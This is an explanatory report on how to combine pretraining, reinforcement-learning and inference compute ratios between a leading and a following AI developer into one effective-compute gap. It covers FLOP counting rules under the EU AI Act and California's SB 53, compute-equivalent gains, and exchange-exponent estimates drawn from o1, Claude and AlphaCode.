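# Combining pretraining, reinforcement-learning and inference compute ratios into one effective-compute gap

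## What an effective-compute gap is and why three ratios give no single answer

An effective-compute gap is an estimate of how far one AI developer's systems are ahead of another's, expressed as a multiple of computing power. A gap of 10 means the developer behind would need ten times its present compute to match the developer ahead, assuming it had no new ideas. Leads are expressed this way mainly because capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit.

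Developers now use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL), and inference (running the finished model). One developer may lead another by a different factor in each. These three factors alone do not determine the effective-compute gap, which also depends on how the three uses of compute combine to produce capability.

### What each kind of compute does to a model

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication inside a chip. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

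A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, which predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little practice at working through problems.

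RL changes the same weights in a different way. The model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code runs.

Inference compute is the compute a developer spends each time somebody uses the model. It doesn't change the weights, and more of it usually produces a longer chain of thought, the intermediate working that a model writes out before its final answer. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, describes RL as training a model in more effective reasoning techniques, and extra inference as allowing it to think for longer. He also points out that a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. So pretraining and RL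 compute are totals, whereas inference compute is an amount per task that a developer can change without retraining the model.

This report calls pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference *stages*. The leader is the developer ahead, and the follower is the developer behind. The *stage ratio* is the leader's compute at a stage divided by the follower's compute at the same stage.

### Scaling laws and orders of magnitude

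A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. For pretraining the usual measure of performance is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts unseen text badly and low when it predicts it well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard wording: as compute, data or model size grows, the loss falls in proportion to a negative power of that resource. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used version:

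L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The second term is the error from the model's finite size, and the third is the error from the finite data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling both the model size and the data quadruples the compute.

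Under a power law, compute has diminishing returns. If the removable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, ten times as much compute cuts that part by about 29 per cent, and each further 29 per cent cut takes another factor of ten. Because equal proportional improvements require equal multiples of compute, people in this field count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, two are a factor of 100, and the number of orders of magnitude in any ratio is its base-10 logarithm.

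Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 100 is two orders of magnitude and a factor of 1,000 is three, so their product, 100,000, is five. An analyst who adds up orders of magnitude from several sources of progress is therefore multiplying the underlying factors, and assuming that multiplying them is right.

RL also has scaling curves, but they have a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves. The curve has three parameters: a ceiling, an exponent that governs how efficiently compute raises the score, and the amount of compute at the curve's midpoint. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score much more near the midpoint than near the ceiling, and neither gain is necessarily equal to the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

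### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ in ability if one team has better methods. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute a fixed reference method would need to match a given system's performance. If last year's method would need 10^27 FLOP to match a new model that took 10^26 to train, the new model has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP relative to last year's method. The *effective-compute gap* is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's.

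Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much the AI systems of 2012 would have needed to be scaled up to match the capabilities of 2018, using only more compute, correspondingly larger models and datasets, and some tuning. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two factors gives 7.5 million.

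Ho and colleagues did the same for language models from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew by a factor of roughly a million and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 22 billion. In orders of magnitude, that is 6 plus 4.3, or 10.3.

Multiplying makes sense in both cases because one factor is an amount of compute and the other is what each unit of it achieves, much as hours worked times output per hour gives total output. The three stage ratios are all ratios of amounts, so this reason for multiplying does not apply to them. A product could still be right if RL or inference raises what each pretraining FLOP achieves, but whether either does is an empirical question about how models behave.

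A related measure, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), expresses a single improvement in terms of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as the factor by which training compute would have to grow, without the improvement, to raise performance by the same amount. In their toy example, a technique applied after training raises a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would, so its CEG is 5. They warn that the technique may still be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra pretraining tends to help with many kinds of task, whereas teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic.

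Effective compute is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that the concept reduces progress to a single dimension and ignores the possibility that one innovation saves a factor of two on a small model and a factor of ten on a large one. The paper still uses the concept as a useful enough abstraction. The effect of scale could be large in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contests the figure of 22,000 and suggests that the algorithmic gain could be as little as 20 for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP. An effective-compute figure therefore applies only to a particular reference method, scale and test of performance.

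### Two developers and three ratios

In a hypothetical example with two developers, the follower uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, 10^25 FLOP for RL and 1 unit of inference compute per task. The leader uses 4×10^26 FLOP for pretraining, 10^26 FLOP for RL and 5 units of inference compute per task.

| Stage | Follower | Leader | Stage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10^26 FLOP | 4×10^26 FLOP | 4 |
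| RL | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10 |
| Inference, per task | 1 unit | 5 units | 5 |

Suppose that the two have equally good algorithms and data, so that only compute differs. Three quick ways of turning the last column into one number give results that differ by a factor of 50.

Multiplying the ratios gives 4 × 10 × 5 = 200. If this is a ratio of pretraining compute, the follower would need 200 times its present pretraining compute, or 2×10^28 FLOP, to match the leader without changing its RL or inference. That would be true only if a tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance exactly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and likewise for inference. The gains would also have to be *orthogonal*, meaning that the size of each does not depend on the others or on scale. Some models of AI progress make similar assumptions for part of the problem. In one, described in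 *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a developer can double training compute, halve inference compute and get the same performance. If that held exactly, the leader's fivefold inference advantage would be equivalent to a fivefold advantage in training compute.

Adding up the training FLOP gives a much smaller figure. The leader has used a total of 5×10^26 FLOP and the follower 1.1×10^26, a ratio of about 4.5. This treats a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining as interchangeable. The leader's tenfold advantage in RL barely affects the ratio, because RL is a small part of both totals. The sum also leaves out inference, because compute per task cannot be added to a one-off total. The 4.5 is a sound comparison of training compute, but using it to compare capability would assume that the leader's longer chains of thought add nothing.

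The smallest of the three ratios is 4, for pretraining. It would be the right answer if the stages had to be combined in fixed proportions, like ingredients in a recipe. Pretraining would then be the leader's *bottleneck*, an input so scarce that adding more of the others helps little, and any RL and inference compute the leader had beyond four times the follower's would be wasted. If the follower's own compute was already in those proportions, it could catch up by scaling all three stages by 4.

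The 200 and the 4 also differ in their *reference unit*, the compute that a gap is a multiple of. The 200 is a multiple of pretraining compute alone, while the 4 is a multiple of the compute in all three stages at once. Changing the unit changes the number even when the rule stays the same, so a gap reported without its reference unit is close to meaningless. For example, under the multiplying rule, a follower that scaled up all three stages together would need only about 5.85 times as much compute in each, because 5.85 × 5.85 × 5.85 is roughly 200.

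### Why the difference matters for the durability of a lead

People who ask about compute gaps usually want to know how long a lead would last, so it helps to convert the gap into time. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a rough rate of 15 times more effective compute a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a 200-fold gap is almost two years of progress. A 4-fold gap is about six months, and a 4.5-fold gap is a few weeks more.

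The growth rate is uncertain, but not by enough to make the answers agree. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, while algorithms have become roughly 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. Together, these give growth of 10 to 30 times a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gap equals 1.6 to 2.3 years, and a 4-fold gap equals five to seven months. These conversions assume that the gap and the growth rate use the same reference unit. They also give only the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will probably have advanced by then.

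A leader that is two years ahead could spend several months on safety testing, or lose access to new chips for a while, and still be in front. With a six-month lead, the same delay could put it behind. The difference between these leads also matters to a government assessing whether restricting a rival's chips has achieved anything, and to an investor valuing the leader's advantage.

How long a lead lasts also depends on which stage it comes from. The follower in the example could match the leader's inference as soon as it had the chips and was willing to pay five times as much per task. Under the multiplying rule, that alone would cut the gap from 200 to 40. To match the leader's pretraining, the follower would need a new training run four times the size of its last one.

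The first step is to count each stage's compute once and convert the counts into a common unit. The next is to choose a rule for combining them and test whether the gains are as independent as the rule assumes. Computing a gap and checking it against what the two developers' models can do is worthwhile only after these steps.

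## Counting each stage's compute once

A stage ratio is meaningful only if both developers' figures cover the same activities and count each activity under only one stage. Pretraining is the easiest stage to count. RL and inference are harder to separate because both consist largely of running a model to produce text, which developers also do to create training data.

### Estimating the FLOP in a training run

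*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the fraction of peak speed they achieved, typically 20 to 60 per cent. The second uses the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text, such as short words) it is trained on. The 6 is the sum of about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for the forward pass, in which the model processes a token, and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N includes only those active weights.

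Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a ratio of 10 from one of 4, but not 4.5 from 4.

Developers often build several models on one base model. Each model's compute count should include the base model's pretraining, since the model could not exist without it. But a total across all of a developer's models should include that pretraining only once.

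### Attempts and updates in reinforcement learning

Generating the attempts in an RL run takes only forward passes, which use about 2 × N FLOP per token. Updating the weights takes about 6 × N FLOP for each token the model learns from. If the model learns from every token once, generation makes up a quarter of the RL compute. If the developer trains on only one attempt in eight, generation makes up almost three-quarters.

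Generating the training data can take a far higher share of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move afterwards took 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

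The RL count should include both generation and updates for both developers. Suppose generation accounts for 60 per cent of each developer's RL compute. If an analyst counts all of the follower's RL compute (10^25 FLOP) but only the leader's updates (4×10^25 FLOP), the RL ratio drops from 10 to 4.

The opposite mistake is to count the RL attempts twice. Generating an attempt is the same kind of work as answering a user, and a company may record both as inference. Suppose each developer spends 10^26 FLOP a year answering users, so neither has an advantage in serving them. Adding the RL attempts to those totals gives 1.6×10^26 FLOP for the leader and 1.06×10^26 for the follower, an apparent inference ratio of 1.5. Multiplying this by the RL ratio of 10 would credit the leader twice for the same attempts.

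In most cases, the purpose of the compute determines which stage it belongs to. Compute that the developer uses to generate text for training the model counts as RL, and compute used to answer users counts as inference. If the developer later trains on a user's conversation, only the training update is added to the RL count, because generating the conversation was already counted as inference.

### Synthetic data, teacher models and failed experiments

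Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. In distillation, a related technique, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models gives rules for most of these activities. Its rules differ from those of Erben and colleagues mainly on synthetic data.

| Compute used for | Where to count it | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
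|---|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | The stage that trains on the data | Include | Exclude if other models could reuse the data |
| Writing public synthetic data | Nowhere | Exclude | Exclude |
| Running a teacher while the student learns from it | The student's training stage | Include, under its general rule | Include |
| Training a teacher or reward model beforehand | Nowhere | Exclude | Exclude |
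| Failed experiments | Nowhere | Exclude | Exclude |

Erben and colleagues argue that reusable synthetic data is like any other dataset, since a developer can store it and train several models on it. They also argue that a developer that buys such data should not appear to have used less compute than one that generates its own. The Commission's rule is better for comparing two developers, because the follower would have to spend the same compute to generate the data that the leader keeps private. Both developers can use public data, so it gives neither an advantage.

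The disagreement probably matters little for pretraining at present. Hugging Face reports that Nvidia used language models to rephrase around 2 trillion tokens of web text. A model with 100 billion active weights would need about 4×10^23 FLOP to do this, or 0.4 per cent of the follower's pretraining compute. Even if the developer threw away nine drafts for each one it kept, the figure would be only 4 per cent.

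Teacher training and failed experiments help the final model by producing better data and better methods. An effective-compute estimate counts those improvements separately, so adding the FLOP used for teachers and failed experiments to a stage would count their benefit twice. An estimate of a developer's total research effort should include that FLOP.

### Inference per task and the inference fleet

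The inference compute for one task is roughly 2 × N FLOP multiplied by the number of tokens the model generates for it, including any attempts it abandons. Multiplying this by the number of tasks gives the total for the fleet, which is all the hardware a developer uses to run its models.

If the leader's fleet is five times the size of the follower's, the leader could give each task five times as much compute, making the per-task ratio 5. It could instead serve five times as many users with answers no better than before. The per-task ratio would then be 1, and the multiplying rule would give a gap of 40 instead of 200.

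Extra copies of a model are still valuable. They bring in revenue, and they can write training data or run experiments for the next model. That work will then be reflected in the next model's training count or methods. Copies can also improve a single answer if many of them attempt the same problem and a checker picks the best result. All their attempts then count towards that one task.

Model size can also cause double counting. If the leader used its fourfold pretraining advantage to double both its model's size and the amount of data, each token would take twice as much compute to generate. A per-task ratio of 5 in FLOP would then mean only 2.5 times as many tokens. The other factor of 2 would come from the larger model, which the pretraining ratio already includes. To avoid this overlap, the running example assumes that both models have the same number of active weights and that the leader's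 extra pretraining compute went entirely into data, so five times the compute per task means five times the tokens.

### The case for adding up the FLOP

Once each activity is assigned to a stage, the simplest summary is the sum of pretraining and RL FLOP. A developer can estimate this total before training starts, and an outsider can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues add that cloud providers could confirm such figures without seeing the model. No benchmark score has all these advantages, and a developer can deliberately make its model score badly.

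A sum also needs no exchange rate between stages. Any such rate is an estimate of how models learn, which other analysts could dispute and new methods could make outdated. With a sum, people mainly argue about what to include. This makes a sum attractive for laws, which need a number that a company and a regulator can both calculate.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced models if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, and the estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

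According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The FAQ also states that a developer may argue that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities the law presumes. The Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a publication date of 18 July 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026. The later date may be a slip, but anyone who relies on the details should check for a revision. The threshold could also change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year.

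California's SB 53, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

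Both laws therefore add RL compute to pretraining compute FLOP for FLOP, and both leave out the compute that a finished model uses on users' tasks. Erben and colleagues justify leaving it out by arguing that users, not the developer, decide how to run a model. This is reasonable for a threshold on developers, but it removes the inference ratio from the comparison.

The sum also needs to be less accurate for a threshold than for a ranking. The follower's total of 1.1×10^26 FLOP and the leader's 5×10^26 each exceed both thresholds, so the laws put the two models in the same class. A ratio is more sensitive to error. If each developer's estimate could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction, the true ratio behind a reported 4.5 could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8.4. Even at 2.4, the leader would have used more FLOP, but that would not show that its model was better.

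### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch thinks this is because OpenAI focused on post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, including RL, and applied it to a smaller model. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 in the same way would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage while rivals were releasing strong models.

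In Epoch's round-number example, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With newer reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so comparing the models by total spending would put GPT-4.5 about nine times ahead of a model that performs equally well.

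These figures are rough. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute, but warns that the exact amounts are uncertain. The estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

The ranking also depends on what the total includes. Epoch counts only the final training run. If experiments are included, it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also says a larger model may have generated training data for a smaller one, in which case the total could include or exclude the larger model's training. Under the Commission's rules, generating private training data would count, but the experiments and the larger model's training would not.

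Even if Epoch is right about the compute, the case doesn't show that addition fails between equally skilled developers. In the illustration, post-training costs $2 million both before and after the technique changes. GPT-5's advantage could therefore come largely from better methods, which a FLOP count doesn't capture. The case is weaker evidence for the leader and the follower, who have the same methods.

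Epoch estimates that most language models used to have about 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute, and that with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 of post-training, tripling post-training raises the total by 2 per cent, while tripling pretraining raises it by 198 per cent. Adding the two stages together would therefore miss almost all of the progress from tripling post-training.

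The distortion shrinks as RL takes a larger share of the compute budget. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. With that split, tripling post-training compute raises the total by 40 per cent, and tripling pretraining compute raises it by 160 per cent. The two changes would raise the total equally only if both stages used the same amount of compute.

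## Converting reinforcement-learning and inference compute into pretraining equivalents

An analyst can measure how much RL and inference improve a model and express that improvement as a multiple of pretraining compute, instead of adding up FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) does this for a single improvement. Converting a stage ratio between two developers takes one more step, because both already have all three stages and differ only in how much compute they put into each.

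### Measuring a compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues measure a CEG in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance, p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, with the improvement, and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the CEG.

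Every model in the comparison should be compute-optimal, meaning its developer chose the model size and amount of data that give the best performance for the compute used. Otherwise C′ includes wasted compute, and the improvement looks larger than it is.

The invented scores below are for a technique that helps large models more than small ones.

| Pretraining compute | Score without the technique | Score with the technique |
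|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 30 | 30 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 45 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50 | 60 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 60 | 75 |

At 10^26 FLOP, the technique raises the score from 50 to 60. A model without it would need 10^27 FLOP to score 60, so the CEG is 10. At 10^25 FLOP, the technique raises the score from 40 to 45. A model without it would reach 45 at about 3.2×10^25 FLOP, so the CEG is only 3.2.

Davidson and colleagues point out an equally valid second definition, the factor by which the improvement lets a developer cut compute without losing performance. An ordinary model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 50. With the technique, scores rise by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a model reaches 50 with about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. The second definition therefore gives a factor of 4.6, whereas the first gave 10 at the same scale.

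On a graph of score against compute, both definitions measure the horizontal distance between the two curves, the first at the improved model's score and the second at the ordinary model's score. They give the same result only if that distance is the same at both scores, which it is not for an improvement whose value changes with scale.

The right definition depends on the question. If both developers used 10^26 FLOP and only the leader had this technique, the follower would need ten times as much compute to catch up, but the leader would lose its advantage if its own compute fell by a factor of 4.6. A government restricting the leader's chips would want to know the factor of 4.6. An effective-compute gap uses the factor of ten, because it measures the compute needed to match a system's performance.

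Step 3 is the hardest in practice because few researchers can afford to train a model ten times larger just to complete a comparison. Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases where a small model with an improvement outperformed a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the CEG is above 20. Where a paper reported scores for models without the improvement at three or more scales, they could also fit a curve to those scores and read C′ off it.

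Either way, the estimate depends heavily on which ordinary models are used for comparison. Prompting Google's PaLM models to reason step by step gave a CEG of about 9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made it a weak standard of comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer Anthropic models, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The CEG fell partly because most of these benchmarks were less mathematical.

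### Having a stage and having ten times more of it

A stage ratio compares two developers that both use a stage, one more than the other. A CEG is easy to use by mistake in its place, but it usually compares a model that has an improvement with one that lacks it.

In the table above, a model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and no technique scores 50. Suppose the follower's 10^25 FLOP of RL raises this to 60, and the leader's 10^26 FLOP of RL would raise the same model to 65. An ordinary model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining, so the follower's RL has a CEG of 10 and the leader's has a CEG of about 32. The leader's tenfold advantage in RL is therefore equivalent to 32 ÷ 10, or 3.2 times as much pretraining. Crediting the leader with the full 32 would assume that the follower did no RL.

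The best-known estimate for reasoning models is a CEG that compares having an RL stage with having none. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained extensively with RL to write long chains of thought. Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed to match it. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided this by GPT-4o's compute.

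The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, and on a mock AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The individual CEGs ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch thinks the reasoning models probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were built on.

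Several assumptions make this figure uncertain. Epoch had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model started from, and it had few models to fit the curve to. It also warns that the calculation may understate the gain because it leaves out other improvements in method. If newer GPT models scored better partly because of better pretraining methods, the curve overstates how much compute improved the scores, and so understates the extra compute needed to match o1.

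Even an exact CEG of 10 would not convert the leader's RL or inference compute ratio into a pretraining equivalent. The follower also trains with RL and lets its model write long chains of thought, so it has most of the same gain. The figure also combines the gains from both stages, since o1 had more RL than GPT-4o and used more inference compute per answer.

### The exchange exponent

Converting a stage ratio requires two slopes. Let g be the number of points that a benchmark score rises for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and h the number of points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. An RL ratio of R then raises the score by h × log10(R) points, and a pretraining ratio of X raises it by g × log10(X) points. The two are equivalent when

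g × log10(X) = h × log10(R), so X = R^(h/g)

The power h/g is the *exchange exponent*. If tenfold more pretraining adds 10 points and tenfold more RL adds 5, the exponent is 0.5. The leader's RL ratio of 10 is then equivalent to a pretraining ratio of 10^0.5, or 3.2, as in the example above. An RL ratio of 100 is equivalent to a pretraining ratio of 10. The same formula works for inference.

An exponent of 1 means that a tenfold increase in compute has the same effect in either stage, which is what multiplying the raw ratios assumes. An exponent of 0 means that more compute in the stage adds nothing. You can also find the exponent without knowing either slope. If 1,000 times more inference has the same effect as 100 times more pretraining, then three orders of magnitude of inference are worth two of pretraining, so the exponent is two thirds.

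The exponent does not depend on how efficient a stage is per FLOP. Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and links this to RL's poor returns. In *How well does RL scale?*, a discussion of his argument on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a constant inefficiency only shifts the curve sideways. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach every score, multiplying RL compute by ten still adds the same number of points. For the slope to be shallower, RL's efficiency has to get worse as training goes on. Ord agreed that the theory was not quite the right shape to explain the slope.

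AlphaCode, a system DeepMind built in 2022 to solve competitive programming problems, shows how to find an exponent from published results. For each problem, it wrote thousands of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten was correct.

Davidson and colleagues compared two versions of the system. A model with about 300 million weights solved more problems with 1 million candidates per problem than a model with about 9 billion weights solved with 1,000. The larger model took roughly 100 times as much compute to train. Because the smaller model did better than the larger one instead of just matching it, generating 1,000 times as many candidates had a CEG above 100. The exponent is therefore greater than log10(100) ÷ log10(1,000), or two thirds.

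This exponent applies to a ratio of candidates, which is not always the same as a ratio of FLOP. Each candidate from the larger model took about 30 times as much compute to generate, so the small model used only about 33 times as much inference compute per problem. Holding inference FLOP fixed, instead of the number of candidates, would give an exponent above 1.3. This difference doesn't affect the leader and the follower, because their models are the same size.

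AlphaCode was also well placed to benefit from extra candidates, because the example tests removed many of the wrong ones using almost no compute. Essays and business plans usually have no such test, so a thousand more drafts would help much less.

### Estimates for reasoning models

For RL, the main public evidence is a pair of graphs of o1's AIME scores that OpenAI published with the model. Ord calculated from these that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore added 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 16, roughly half as many. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL alone would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

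In a later OpenAI graph, the score on another version of the AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor, o3. That is again about 16 points for each tenfold increase. Ord also observes that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, could match o1's performance with about a third as many tokens. He finds a similar threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker support because OpenAI has not published how much RL went into GPT-5.

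These two graphs compare RL with inference but don't show the effect of pretraining. To convert both into pretraining equivalents, Ord uses older estimates that 1,000 times more inference is equivalent to about 100 times more training compute. One of his sources is *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which studied techniques that let a developer use more compute for one and less for the other. The older rate gives inference an exponent of two thirds. RL has half the slope of inference, so its exponent is one third. By Ord's conversion, matching 100 times more pretraining would take about 1,000,000 times more RL.

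Ord calls this an educated guess, and the pretraining link is its weakest part. That link applies a rate estimated before reasoning models existed to a slope from one mathematics competition and one company's models. Any error in the inference rate also carries over in full to the RL exponent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the RL slope is thin, because it consists of a few points on graphs from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures, and advises caution about the factor of 10,000. Ord partly answers the concern about missing figures by noting that OpenAI later published a version of the o1 graphs that labels the relative amounts of compute, which confirms that they span a factor of 100.

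Epoch's stronger objection is that a better RL method can change the slope. It cites experiments in which one method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show the slope at the largest scale. But OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the training bill, and Epoch thinks methods and training tasks have probably improved a lot since then. If the RL slope has doubled and the pretraining slope hasn't changed, the RL exponent is two thirds instead of one third. The leader's tenfold advantage would then be equivalent to 4.6 times as much pretraining instead of 2.2.

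The commenter in *How well does RL scale?* also thinks the effect is real but smaller than Ord estimates. He guesses that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, compared with Ord's 3 times. His range corresponds to an exponent between a half and two thirds. He gives three possible reasons why RL becomes less efficient as it grows. A model that nearly always succeeds learns little from another success, though this may apply to pretraining too. A model can also overfit, improving at its training tasks but not at the benchmark, though more varied tasks would reduce this. Finally, attempts get longer, so each reward takes more compute.

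Ord calculated how longer attempts could reduce the gains from reinforcement-learning compute. During the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the slope of the score against the logarithm of compute. A developer could avoid this by keeping attempts short, although hard problems often need long ones.

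The Claude models can be used to check Ord's exponent for inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, a mode in which it writes out more reasoning first. Epoch AI compared the two modes and attributed about half of the total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extended thinking. The split is on a logarithmic scale, so a total CEG of 10 becomes two factors of about 3.2. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a gain of 3.2 implies an exponent of about 0.4 to 0.5.

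That may be too low, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord compared the models at equal numbers of tokens, using the same data, and concluded that longer chains of thought accounted for most of the gain. If chains 30 times as long accounted for all of a tenfold gain, the exponent would be about 0.7. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 is based on the central CEG of 10, but Epoch's individual estimates varied much more widely.

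*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate based on many models. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group used to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. One group needed about 111,000 tokens, while the group with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens, which would make the exponent 0.71. But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,000, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which gives an exponent of 0.86. Both exponents are within the range of 0.5 to 1 implied by an estimate he attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference.

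The groups he compares contain models from different companies and periods, so better methods may explain part of the difference between them. He also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and larger models usually use more FLOP to generate each token.

The table applies these exponents to the leader's RL ratio of 10 and inference ratio of 5. Each result is the pretraining ratio that would have the same effect.

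| Stage | Basis of the estimate | Exponent | Equivalent pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Ord | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| RL | LessWrong commenter's guess | 0.5 to 0.67 | 3.2 to 4.6 |
| Inference | Ord | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| Inference | Claude models | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| Inference | AlphaCode | Above 0.67 | Above 2.9 |
| Inference | Ruiloba Portilla | 0.71 to 0.86 | 3.2 to 4.0 |

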